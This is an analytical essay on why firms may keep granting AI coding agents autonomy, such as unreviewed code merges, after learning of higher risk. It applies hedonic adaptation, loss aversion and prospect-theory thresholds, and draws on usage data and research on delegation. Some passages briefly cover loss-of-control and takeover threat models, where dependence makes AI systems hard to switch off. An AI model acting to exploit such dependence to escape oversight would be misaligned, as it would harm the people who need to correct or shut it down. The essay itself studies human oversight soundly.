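# Hedonic adaptation and loss aversion as barriers to withdrawing autonomy granted to AI

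## The argument, step by step

People and organisations increasingly let AI systems act without asking first, and some may later want to withdraw that permission. Behavioural economics suggests one reason they might fail. Once people get used to a convenience, they feel its removal as a loss, and that loss matters more to them than the prospect of gaining the convenience did. A firm could therefore keep tolerating a danger from an AI system that would have stopped it from switching the system on in the first place.

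Suppose a software firm uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests programs on its own. At first, an engineer reviews every change before merging it into the firm's main code. In January, the firm lets the agent merge changes without review. Releases come faster, the engineers move on to other work, and a year goes by. Then the firm learns that merging without review carries a 3% chance each year of a serious security breach. Its managers agree that in January they would not have accepted a risk above 2%. They must now decide whether to bring the review back.

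The figures are made up, but some firms do work this way. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. The team also built clones of outside services such as Slack to test its programs against. McCarthy, a co-founder of the company, writes of these clones that "what was unthinkable six months ago is now routine". He is referring to the economics of cloning, not the lack of human review, but the remark gives some idea of how fast a working practice can become settled.

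A milder version reached many more people in August 2026, when Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. In this mode, an automated check clears each action instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users had already been approving 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic suspects that many people were clicking by reflex, but it acknowledges that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, so the 97% is weak evidence of carelessness. An administrator can turn auto mode off with a single setting.

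### What a firm grants and what it can take back

*Granted autonomy* is permission for an AI system to act or decide without a person approving each step. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates an AI system's permissions, the actions it has authority to take, from its affordances, the access it technically has. The coding agent had the access to merge its own work from the first day, but it didn't have permission until January.

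*Withdrawal* means taking back granted autonomy, or access to an AI system, after people have begun to use it. The firm could withdraw only the permission, so that the agent would still write code, but an engineer would again approve each merge. It could drop the product, and the engineers would write the code themselves. Or the vendor could retire the model, the trained system underneath, and the firm would have the same product running on a successor that behaves a little differently. Without the permission, engineers would have to spend hours checking code, and without the product, they would lose its help. When a vendor retires a model, users may mainly miss its familiar manner, as many did when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Because these losses differ, evidence about a retired model may not apply to a revoked permission.

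Revoking a permission is also the easiest of these. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and also examined five commercial agents. It found that most of the commercial agents let users change permissions after granting them, while few of the research systems let users edit or revoke earlier grants. If the coding firm leaves its agent's permissions in place, the reason is unlikely to be that it has no way to revoke them.

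### The psychological terms

In *hedonic adaptation*, the pleasure or pain of a lasting change fades as people get used to it. A family that moves from a main road to a quiet street enjoys the silence for a few weeks and then stops noticing it. A person's *reference point* is the state they compare an outcome with when judging whether it is a gain or a loss. If two employees each get a £500 bonus, the one who expected nothing is delighted, while the one who expected £1,000 feels cheated.

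*Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For example, losing a £20 note upsets people more than finding one pleases them. Economists write the strength of the effect as λ (lambda), so at λ = 2 the lost £20 would weigh as much as a gain of £40. For AI, the important contrast is between a loss and a *forgone gain*, a benefit one could have had but never did. Customers hardly think about free delivery if their shop never offered it, but they complain when the shop stops offering it.

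The *endowment effect* is the tendency to ask more to give something up than one would pay to get it. Someone who would have paid at most £60 for a concert ticket may refuse to sell it for £100 once they own it. The £60 is their *willingness to pay*, and the lowest price at which they would sell is their *willingness to accept*. *Status quo bias* is a preference for the current arrangement because it is the current one, beyond what the costs of changing justify. For example, a household may stay with an expensive energy supplier for years even though switching would take ten minutes.

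A *switching cost*, by contrast, is the real time, money, skill or output lost in changing from one arrangement to another, and taking it into account is not a bias. A tenant who stays put because a removal van would cost more than a cheaper flat would save has calculated correctly. If the coding firm restored its review, its releases would slow and it might need new staff, and some of its engineers may be out of practice at reading code.

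Two other motives can look like loss aversion if we see only the complaint. One is attachment, a fondness for a particular thing that no equivalent would replace. The other is *reactance*, the urge to resist when someone else takes away a freedom. For example, an employee who almost never works from home may still resent being forbidden to do so.

### The premises, and what would refute them

The argument then runs as follows.

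1. After some months of use, the convenience of granted autonomy becomes normal, and people stop noticing it as a benefit.
2. Their reference point moves with it, from approving each step to not having to.
3. They therefore judge withdrawal as a loss, and not as a return to an arrangement they once found acceptable.
4. That loss weighs more with them than the same convenience did when it was only a gain they might forgo.
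5. Firms behave in the same way as individuals.
6. So people and firms keep granted autonomy at levels of risk at which they would not have granted it.

The conclusion depends on two thresholds. The *granting threshold* is the level of risk above which a person would refuse to grant autonomy, and the *withdrawing threshold* is the level above which they would take it back. The coding firm's granting threshold was 2%, and new evidence puts the risk at 3%. If its withdrawing threshold is also 2%, the firm reinstates review. If a year of convenience has raised that threshold to 4%, the agent keeps merging code that nobody reads, even though everyone at the firm believes the 3% figure.

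Repeated surveys of the same users could refute the first premise by showing that people value the convenience as much after a year as in the first week. Even if the premise holds, people might readily give up a benefit they no longer notice. The argument therefore requires both that the pleasure of having the convenience fades and that the pain of losing it stays strong, and each claim needs its own evidence.

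The claim about the reference point would fail if, a year on, people still saw step-by-step approval as normal and the agent's freedom as an extra. That could well happen where a firm granted the permission as a trial with an end date. If managers who restore a review describe it mainly as regaining safety and mention the lost hours only as an afterthought, they are not judging withdrawal as the kind of loss the third premise requires.

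For the fourth premise the telling comparison is one of prices. Suppose that researchers gave some teams a year of granted autonomy at random, covered every real cost of going back, and asked what payment the teams would take to give it up. If they asked no more than comparable teams would pay to get it, the premise would be false. (The feared breach is a loss too, and loss aversion enlarges it in January and a year later alike. Only a change in how the convenience counts can push the two thresholds apart.)

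The step from people to firms looks like the weakest in the argument. Decision Design's *Why Users Hate Losing Things They Never Bought* recounts the economist John List's work with traders at a sports card show and a pin market. Inexperienced traders kept what they had been given 72% of the time. Experienced traders did so 48% of the time, close to the rate expected with no endowment effect. A firm with a risk committee may resemble the experienced traders, but those traders swap things all day, and few managers are likely to have had much practice revoking an AI agent's permissions.

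The conclusion would be wrong if firms that already rely on an agent withdrew it at the same level of risk at which similar firms without one decline to start. But finding that firms tolerate more risk before withdrawing an agent would not prove the conclusion, because switching costs and learning also give them good reason to do so. After a year, a firm may know that the agent is worth more than it guessed in January, and it would have accepted a 3% risk then if it had known this.

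Some findings are hard to reconcile with the conclusion. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users become significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users moved towards approving actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. In the survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted, but 56.1% said they would never grant root access, meaning full control of the machine. These findings don't settle the coding case. Seeing an agent make a mistake is different from hearing about a 3% risk, and interrupting an agent doesn't withdraw its standing permission. The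 practitioners who said they would never grant root access also haven't yet spent a year benefiting from it.

Loss aversion is also distinct from automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Automation bias might stop the managers from believing the 3% figure, whereas loss aversion would stop them from acting on it even if they believed it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) pairs automation bias with its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for relying on the algorithm. Where algorithm aversion is strong, people should find it easy to withdraw autonomy, perhaps too easy.

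### Who has argued something like it

No work found so far makes the full argument, from the fading of the convenience to the gap between the thresholds. Several works reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning.

The most developed account is Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). It responds to the common claim that people can always switch a dangerous computer off. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that this often works, but only if someone can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last of these conditions. Once finance, logistics or medicine relies on an AI-mediated process, an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop it, yet find stopping it increasingly hard because it has no workable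 alternative. For Sienicki and Sienicki, what matters is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice, regardless of their formal right to do so.

That reasoning does not depend on loss aversion, since managers who weighed gains and losses equally would meet the same obstacle. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think the outcome is inevitable, and they propose independent fallback systems, retained human expertise, and tested transition procedures as remedies. This gives a way to distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the coding firm had kept trained reviewers on its payroll all year, ready to start on Monday. The dependence that Sienicki and Sienicki describe would then be nearly gone, so if the managers still hesitated, loss aversion could be the reason.

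In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) bases his version of the argument on lost skill and on institutions. He imagines an AI that serves people's interests faithfully and decides better than they do. People hand over more and more decisions because deciding for themselves brings worse results, and institutions come to resist human decision-making, much as a court places someone under a guardian. People never receive a warning about the AI. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out a related argument in numbered premises and includes the sensible objection that people already own software far superior to them at its task and do not generally seem disempowered by it.

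*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) identifies the obstacle as a change in what people want. "Preference inversion" occurs when a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it unaided to the required standard, and discounts or denies having lost anything. All three conditions must hold, so the term excludes someone who delegates for good reasons and knows what they are losing. A person with preference inversion gives the lost skill no weight, whereas the manager in the loss-aversion argument gives the lost convenience too much.

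*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) derives lock-in from users' incentives. It defines a user's benefit as U = P/C + rn, where P is the quality of the outcome, C is the effort, and rn grows with the number of adopters, n. Delegating reduces effort, so adoption benefits users at first. But P falls as n rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to check, and the collective result is one nobody would have chosen.

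*The Cost of Reversal* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, is closer to the firm's everyday experience. It argues that by the time a firm tries to withdraw a capability, people have come to rely on it as their normal way of working, which leaves the off switch "operationally available and politically unusable". The post offers no measurements, and it attributes the problem to lost habit, which is largely a switching cost.

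Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) come closest to the psychological premises in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave people an AI assistant for a few minutes and then removed it, after which some gave up sooner on problems. The researchers suggest that people's reference point for how long a task should take had shifted, a process they compare to hedonic adaptation. Each use of the AI would make unaided work feel harder and the next use more tempting. They did not test this mechanism, and it concerns effort, not the risk at which someone would revoke a permission.

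Other authors bring in loss aversion at a different point in the argument. *It's Not the AI* (2025) lists it with status quo bias among the human weaknesses that make AI appealing, and *Humans’ Use of AI Assistance*, in *Management Science*, examines how it affects people's willingness to delegate decisions in the first place.

### Why it matters after a warning

Proposals for governing AI agents often assume that an agent's permissions will change with the evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets the goal that current evidence, among other things, should continuously justify an agent's authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks, and calls for continuous validation and automated revocation. By that standard, the coding firm's agent would lose its permission on the day the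 3% figure arrives. If the argument is right, people left to themselves will predictably keep permissions in place longer than the evidence supports. Automated revocation might prevent this, provided that nobody who misses the convenience can override it.

Some fear a more serious outcome, that dangerous AI systems will stay in use even after warnings. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they one day decide they must. One obstacle he identifies is society's dependence on AI. He argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible downsides of restraint grow, even though the risks of carrying on would probably outweigh them. He rates this obstacle "difficult" to reverse, the middle of three grades. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272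 experts, likewise describes overreliance as "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized", though this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

Barnett would ideally halt the training of more powerful systems and let people keep using the existing ones, because this would cause less material loss and political difficulty. He does not mention loss aversion, but it would favour the same design, because the public would forgo a gain rather than lose something they already have. Loss aversion would also count against any plan to deploy systems first and withdraw them if trouble appears, because once people had used the systems, it would take more serious trouble to make them accept withdrawal.

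Even so, a large enough risk would exceed even the higher threshold. If the yearly chance of a breach were 30%, the coding firm's managers would bring the reviewers back whether they had set the threshold at 2% or 4%. Loss aversion could keep a danger in place only if the yearly chance of a breach were between those two figures.

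## How a new convenience becomes the normal state

In January, the coding firm's engineers notice every hour that the agent saves them. A year later, they would probably notice the savings only if they had to work those hours again. The argument assumes this shift in its first two premises, and psychologists have a simple equation for it.

### The updating rule

Let x(t) be the benefit that a person has in month t, and r(t) that person's reference point. What the person feels is the difference, x(t) − r(t). Each month the reference point moves part of the way towards what the person actually has:

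r(t+1) = r(t) + a[x(t) − r(t)]

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the speed of adaptation. At a = 0 the person never gets used to anything, and at a = 1 they treat the benefit they had last month as normal this month.

Suppose the agent's freedom to merge is worth 10 units to an engineer. Her reference point starts at 0, because she has always reviewed everything, and a = 0.3. At first she feels the full 10 units as a gain. Her reference point then rises by 0.3 × 10 = 3, so a month later she feels a gain of only 7. It next rises by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1, to 5.1, and so on. If the firm withdrew the permission, x would fall to 0 and she would feel a loss as large as her reference point.

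| Months since the grant | Reference point | Felt gain while she keeps it | Felt loss if the firm withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 12 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

After two months, losing the convenience would already affect her more than having it still does. After a year, she hardly notices it, but if it were withdrawn, she would feel nearly all of it as a loss.

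The last two columns always add up to 10, though. Withdrawal after two months would take her from +4.9 to −5.1, and withdrawal after a year from +0.1 to −9.9. Both are drops of 10 units, the same size as the lift she got in January. So adaptation alone cannot make the thresholds for granting and withdrawing autonomy differ. It turns a forgone gain into a loss of the same size, and the thresholds differ only if people then give that loss more weight than an equal gain.

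*Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) traces the equation back to the psychologist Harry Helson, who took the neutral level to be the simple average of everything a person had experienced. On that view, a fancy dinner last year affects how tonight's meal feels as much as one last week. The updating rule instead gives recent experience more weight. The paper illustrates this with someone who sells 3, 5, 12, 4, 5, 5 and 5 encyclopaedias from Monday to Sunday, with a = 0.5. Five sales feel like +2 on Tuesday but −1 on Friday, because Wednesday's twelve raised the standard.

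They also list cases that don't fit the rule. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 felt poor for the rest of their lives, although a recency-weighted average would have lowered their standard within a few years. A Christmas bonus, meanwhile, probably doesn't make anyone less satisfied with their ordinary salary in January. People seem to exclude some experiences from the comparison.

Pleasure can fade in two ways, which complicates the argument about AI. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a man newly locked in a seven-foot cell, so miserable that a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. If his neutral level then shifts, the small cell becomes bearable and he cares a good deal about getting the larger one. If he instead becomes desensitised, he cares less about either cell. The argument needs the shift, because an engineer whose neutral level has moved would strongly dislike the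 return of review, while a desensitised one would not much mind. Both would say in a survey in month twelve that they hardly notice the convenience any more, so their answers would not show which change had happened.

*The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have modelled this kind of adaptation too closely on the senses, as though getting used to a benefit were like getting used to a smell. Frederick and Loewenstein also mention changes in people's goals, interests and attention. The coding firm's engineers have moved on to other projects, so bringing back review would take time away from work they now care about, whether or not their neutral level had shifted.

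### How well people adapt

The best-known image for this adaptation is the "hedonic treadmill", from a 1971 essay by the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell. If every improvement soon becomes the new normal, people must keep improving their circumstances just to stay as happy as they were.

Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the idea in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978). They compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and with 29 paralysed accident victims whom researchers had interviewed earlier. The winners were no happier than the people who had not won, and they took significantly less pleasure in everyday events. This may be because they had got used to what the money bought, and because ordinary pleasures seemed weaker compared with the memory of winning.

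The study is too small to justify its fame. With 22 people in each group, only a large difference in happiness was likely to show up. Nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won, so the comparison also lacks a baseline. And the study examined how people felt about money they still had, so it is relevant to how pleasure fades but hardly at all to the pain of losing the money.

Panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions year after year, avoid the second weakness because they survey people before the event as well as after it. In the 2000s, such studies followed people through widowhood, marriage, divorce and unemployment. According to *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, these studies overturned the assumption that people can adapt to any circumstances. Most people's happiness is fairly stable, but some events change it permanently.

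The updating rule doesn't allow for partial adaptation, because under a constant benefit the reference point always reaches the level of the benefit eventually. Suppose instead that the engineer's reference point stops at 6. She keeps enjoying 4 units of the convenience for as long as she has it, and any extra weight on losses applies to 6 units, not 10. Partial adaptation therefore narrows the gap between the thresholds but doesn't close it. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest a related change, adding a constant for experiences that are pleasant without any comparison. Their example is pizza, which can taste good even when it is quite average.

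It is hard to say how much of this applies to a coding agent, because marriage and unemployment affect most of a person's life and a skipped code review doesn't. People may adapt to small conveniences faster and more fully than to any of the events in the panels, but a yearly question about life satisfaction is too coarse to show whether they do.

### Quicker up than down

In *Reference Point Adaptation* (2007), Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues tried to measure how far people's reference points move after a gain or a loss. They asked 138 finance students to imagine that a share they had bought at $30 had risen to $36 last month, and to name the price today that would make them just as happy as that rise had. The average answer was $40.24. If equal happiness requires an equal distance above the reference point, the students' reference point had moved up by $4.24. Another 141 students imagined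 a fall from $30 to $24, and said it would take a further fall to $21.49 to make them as sad again, so their reference point had moved down by only $2.51.

The questions were hypothetical, so the researchers also had 100 students trade for small sums of real money. After a share had gained or lost $6, each student named the lowest price at which they would sell it before a final coin toss. The researchers used these prices to estimate how far the reference point had shifted, and found an average of $5.93 after gains and $5.34 after losses. The shift was about 10% smaller after a loss than after a gain, compared with about 41% smaller in the hypothetical questions.

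The second set of figures also depends on an assumption about how quickly the value of extra dollars declines. Arkes and colleagues assumed a much steeper decline than the standard estimate, because the standard estimate gave no solution for some of the students' prices. They report that an intermediate rate made the asymmetry look stronger, if anything.

If the same holds for granted autonomy, the reference point would rise quickly when the convenience arrives and fall more slowly after it is gone. Arkes and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain Uri Gneezy's earlier finding that people in a trading experiment behaved as though a share's highest past price were their reference point. Similarly, a firm that gave its agent the widest permissions for one busy month might keep judging every later arrangement against that month. But these are short experiments with share prices, and they don't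 estimate how fast people adapt to an agent over months of work.

In one variation, some students imagined that they had sold the share at $36 and later bought it back at the same price. Their reference point rose by $5.84 instead of $4.24, presumably because the sale closed the old mental account. The effect was smaller with real money and did not appear in another set of hypothetical questions about a coin toss. If the effect is real, a firm that formally ends a trial and then grants the permission again might make the new arrangement feel normal sooner than a firm that lets the trial continue.

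### When people know it will end

The discussion so far has assumed that the reference point comes from past experience. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a rival account in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), in which people compare an outcome with what they recently expected to get. In their account, someone who has enjoyed a benefit for years may not feel its end as a loss if she expected it to end.

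Frederick and Loewenstein had already collected, under the name "feedforward", some hints that expectations matter. The income that people regard as sufficient depends partly on what they expect to earn. Prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the most frustrating, and escape attempts are common near the end, perhaps because they have begun adapting to freedom they don't yet have.

The two accounts come apart when a firm grants autonomy for a fixed period. Suppose that the coding firm had allowed unreviewed merging as a six-month pilot. By the updating rule, the engineer's reference point reaches 8.8 after six months, whatever anyone told her about the end date. On Kőszegi and Rabin's account it depends on her beliefs. If she thought the permission would continue with probability p, she compares its end with a p chance of still having 10 units, which makes a felt loss of 10p. An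 engineer who was certain that the pilot would end feels no loss of this kind. One who gave it even odds feels a loss of 5, and one who was 90% sure of a renewal feels a loss of 9. (All of them still lose the saved hours themselves, which the model counts separately.)

An end date for a pilot should help only if people believe it. If a firm has renewed its last three pilots, its staff will expect it to renew the fourth, even if the policy document gives an end date.

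Managers may also misjudge their own future reactions. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue from evidence in several domains that people exaggerate how closely their future tastes will resemble their present ones. In their model, people who form habits decide as time passes to consume more than they had planned. A manager who approves the pilot in January could sincerely intend to end it in June, because going back to human review still looks easy in January.

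The trading experiments cannot decide between the two accounts. Arkes and colleagues used coin tosses to stop students from expecting a winning share to keep winning. After a rise from $20 to $26, for instance, the next price was equally likely to be $30 or $22. But the average of those is $26, so what the students had and what they could expect were the same, and a reference point near $26 fits either account. (Expectations alone would not explain why it moved less after losses.)

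A better test would distinguish the updating rule from the expectation account. Researchers could have two randomly chosen groups of teams give an AI the same autonomy for six months, but tell only one group in advance that the arrangement would end. The researchers would check that those teams believed this, then ask both groups how much compensation they would want to give up the arrangement. The updating rule predicts that both groups would ask for about the same amount, while the expectation account predicts that the teams that knew the end date would ask for less.

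### What users of a coding agent do over time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study behind the Digital Watch summary mentioned earlier, is the closest thing to a record of people getting used to AI autonomy. It covers interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval (full auto-approval) in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users at around 10 sessions.

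The argument would lead us to expect the rise in auto-approval, but several other things would also produce it. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before each action. As Anthropic acknowledges, some users will have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Auto-approval would rise among these users even if their reference points stayed the same.

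Learned trust is another possible explanation, and Anthropic emphasises it because the rise is gradual. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People who check a tool less because it fails less have correctly learned that it is more reliable. Experienced users may also take on longer jobs, and approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. In separate data from Anthropic's programming interface, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

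Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in mid-February must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from their first week to let the agent run. If so, the curve could rise without any individual having changed much.

People who interrupt an agent are plainly still paying attention, but they may also have adapted to its autonomy, since a person can watch an agent closely while taking for granted that it doesn't stop to ask. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions, and even experienced users did leave about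 91% of turns alone.

The study did not take autonomy away from any users. To test whether their reference points had moved, Anthropic would have to bring the prompts back for a random sample of new and experienced users and compare how much each group minded, controlling for the harder tasks that experienced users had taken on. The figures show that more experienced users grant more autonomy, but learned trust and changed settings could explain that without adaptation.

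Many newcomers now begin with an agent that rarely asks for approval, because auto mode is the default on several plans. Under the updating rule, their reference point may start close to 10. They would not go through months of fading pleasure, and switching to step-by-step approval could feel like a loss even in their first week.

### Where developers stop

If each new freedom given to AI became normal and made the next one look small, developers with enough exposure might end up accepting almost anything. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they have done so yet. The study surveyed developers at Microsoft, where AI tools are common and encouraged. It asked where in their work they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models sorted 1,535 answers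 from 448 developers by majority vote onto a five-level scale, from no AI at all to full automation. Two researchers recoded a sample and agreed closely with the models.

In 74% of the answers, the developer would at most let AI produce work that a person must approve before it takes effect. In another 10%, the developer would let the AI decide and act but keep a veto, and in 16% the developer accepted full automation. The coding firm's agent falls in or near the last group.

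How much autonomy developers would accept depended heavily on the work. The odds of accepting a higher level were 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security as for ordinary development. They were 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 0.33 times as high for a category that included mentoring, communication and learning. People who saw a task as part of their professional identity were also less willing to let AI make the decisions in it. One developer didn't want to hand over a design and have the AI write all the code, because they enjoyed coding.

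Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, as adaptation would predict, while years of building software made no clear difference. But the survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show whether experience made developers more comfortable with AI or whether those already comfortable took it up earlier. Choudhuri and colleagues expect the accepted level of autonomy to shift, perhaps with the next model release. The developers were also describing what they wanted in coming years. Under 15% of those invited responded, and the researchers dropped 412 respondents whose answers had too little content, so the results come from people who cared enough to write something substantial.

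Even so, experience seems to have had a modest influence. All the measured factors together, including the type of work and the developer's taste for risk, explained about 7% of the variation in accepted autonomy. Adding stable differences between individuals raised that to 49%. Two developers with the same years of AI use could easily accept different levels of autonomy, which would be surprising if exposure alone wore down everyone's objections.

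## Why withdrawal is weighed as a loss

Adaptation alone can't separate the two thresholds, so the argument also needs losses to weigh more than equal gains. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, has formulas for this weighting, and both thresholds can be derived from them. The thresholds do differ, but the reason is less alarming than one might expect.

### The value function

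Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, reported that people give too little weight to probable outcomes compared with certain ones, which pushes them towards gambling when one option is a sure loss. The coding firm's managers face this choice once the agent's freedom has become normal. They would certainly lose the convenience by withdrawing that freedom, while the breach might never happen.

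Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers to the theory. Their value function has one formula for gains and another for losses:

v(x) = x^α when x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β when x is a loss

Here x is the gain or loss, measured from the reference point, and v(x) is how much it matters to the person. The exponents α (alpha) and β (beta) determine how quickly each extra unit matters less, and λ is the strength of loss aversion. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. At these values, a gain of 10 units counts for 10^0.88, or about 7.6, and a loss of 10 units counts for about −17.1. A loss of 20 units counts for about −31.4, a little less than twice as much as a loss of 10.

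A further formula describes how people treat the probability of a loss:

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

In this formula, p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight people give it, and δ (delta) determines how far the two differ. At δ = 1 they are equal. The median estimate of δ for losses was 0.69, which gives a probability of 0.01 a weight of about 0.04 and a probability of 0.5 a weight of about 0.45. People therefore give small risks too much weight and moderate and large risks too little.

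All these numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure sums of money in three one-hour sessions. Each student received $25 whatever they chose, so nobody lost any money. The typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was winning at least $202. They considered an even chance of losing $200 about as bad as a sure loss of $89, so they would have taken that gamble rather than lose $95 for certain.

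### The granting threshold and the withdrawing threshold

Let b be the benefit of granting autonomy, which the firm is sure to get, and let H be the size of a harm that happens with probability p. In January, the managers' reference point includes neither. If they value the benefit and the harm separately and add the results, granting autonomy is worth

b^0.88 − λw(p)H^0.88

It helps to express the danger as a single number:

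K = w(p)(H/b)^0.88

K is how large the danger seems to the managers relative to the benefit, before loss aversion enlarges the danger. Granting autonomy has positive value for them only when λK is below 1, so they grant it only when K is below 1/λ, which is 0.44.

A year later, if the managers have adapted fully, their reference point includes b. Keeping the autonomy no longer feels like a gain but still carries the risk of harm, so keeping it is worth −λw(p)H^0.88. Withdrawing it removes the risk but loses the benefit, so withdrawal is worth −λb^0.88. Both options are now losses, so λ multiplies both and cancels out. The managers withdraw only when K is above 1.

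The same cancellation occurs when researchers measure loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that researchers cannot estimate λ from gambles that contain only losses, so an experiment has to mix gains with losses.

When K lies between 0.44 and 1, people keep autonomy that they would not have granted. Suppose the harm has a 50% chance of occurring and would be 2.3 times as large as the benefit, so p = 0.5 and H = 2.3b. The weight w(0.5) is 0.454 and 2.3^0.88 is 2.08, so K is about 0.94. In January the managers would have refused the permission, since 0.94 is more than double their limit of 0.44. A year later they leave the agent's permission in place, although the expected harm is 0.5 × 2.3b, or 1.15b, which exceeds the benefit.

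The threshold for withdrawing autonomy rises gradually. If the reference point has moved a fraction f of the way to b, keeping the autonomy feels like a gain of (1 − f)b and withdrawing it feels like a loss of fb. The managers then withdraw it when K is above f^0.88 + (1 − f)^0.88/λ. With the speed of adaptation used earlier, a = 0.3, this threshold starts at 0.44 and reaches 0.67 after one month, 0.86 after three and 0.96 after six. With these values, a firm that wanted to revisit its decision before adapting much would have to do so within weeks.

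### What adaptation takes away

In this model, loss aversion makes people cautious in January, when only the harm counts as a loss. Adaptation then removes that caution by turning the convenience into a potential loss as well. Loss aversion is therefore not what makes people cling to the agent, though its name might suggest so.

The coding firm is the clearest example of this when the model is simplified by setting the exponents and δ to 1, so that K is the expected harm divided by the benefit. In January, the firm's managers would have accepted a risk of at most 2%, so 0.02 × H/b must equal 0.44, and the harm from a breach must be about 22 times the yearly benefit. Their threshold for withdrawing is reached when K equals 1, at a risk of 4.5% (the earlier example supposed 4%). But 4.5% is also the neutral level, where the expected harm equals the benefit.

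At a 3% risk, the expected harm is about two-thirds of the benefit. Managers who keep the agent are therefore making the same choice as someone who compared only expected harm and benefit, ignoring whether each was a gain or a loss relative to the status quo. If anything, their mistake was in January, when they would have turned down a 3% risk that was worth taking.

The lost caution may still have been valuable. A firm that doesn't know its risk, or couldn't recover from a breach, has good reason to want a margin of safety. Loss aversion happened to supply one, but after a year of convenience it no longer does. A firm that needs such a margin would have to set it as a written rule, because its managers' reluctance won't last.

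With the 1992 estimates restored, the thresholds also depend on how likely the harm is. The table gives each threshold as expected harm in multiples of b, so the neutral level is 1.00 in every row.

| Chance of harm | Managers refuse to grant above | Managers withdraw above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 1.23 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 1.20 |

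The withdrawing threshold is above the neutral level only in the last three rows, and only slightly. Loss aversion can't explain the excess, because λ has cancelled out. At even odds, part of the excess comes from giving a 50% chance a weight of 0.45, and part from the exponent, which makes a harm of 2.3b seem only 2.08 times as large as the benefit. Tversky and Kahneman's students showed the same willingness to gamble, making the riskier choice 87% of the time when losses had a probability of 50% or more.

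Some other factor must be involved when people do not withdraw autonomy even though the danger is far above the neutral level. The most likely one is harm that falls on others. Suppose the coding firm's customers would bear 80% of the cost of a breach, and the managers count only the firm's own fifth. At even odds, they would not withdraw autonomy until the total harm exceeded 12.3b, five times the threshold if the firm bore all of it. They would also have been five times too willing to grant autonomy in January, so this problem begins with the grant and does not come from adaptation.

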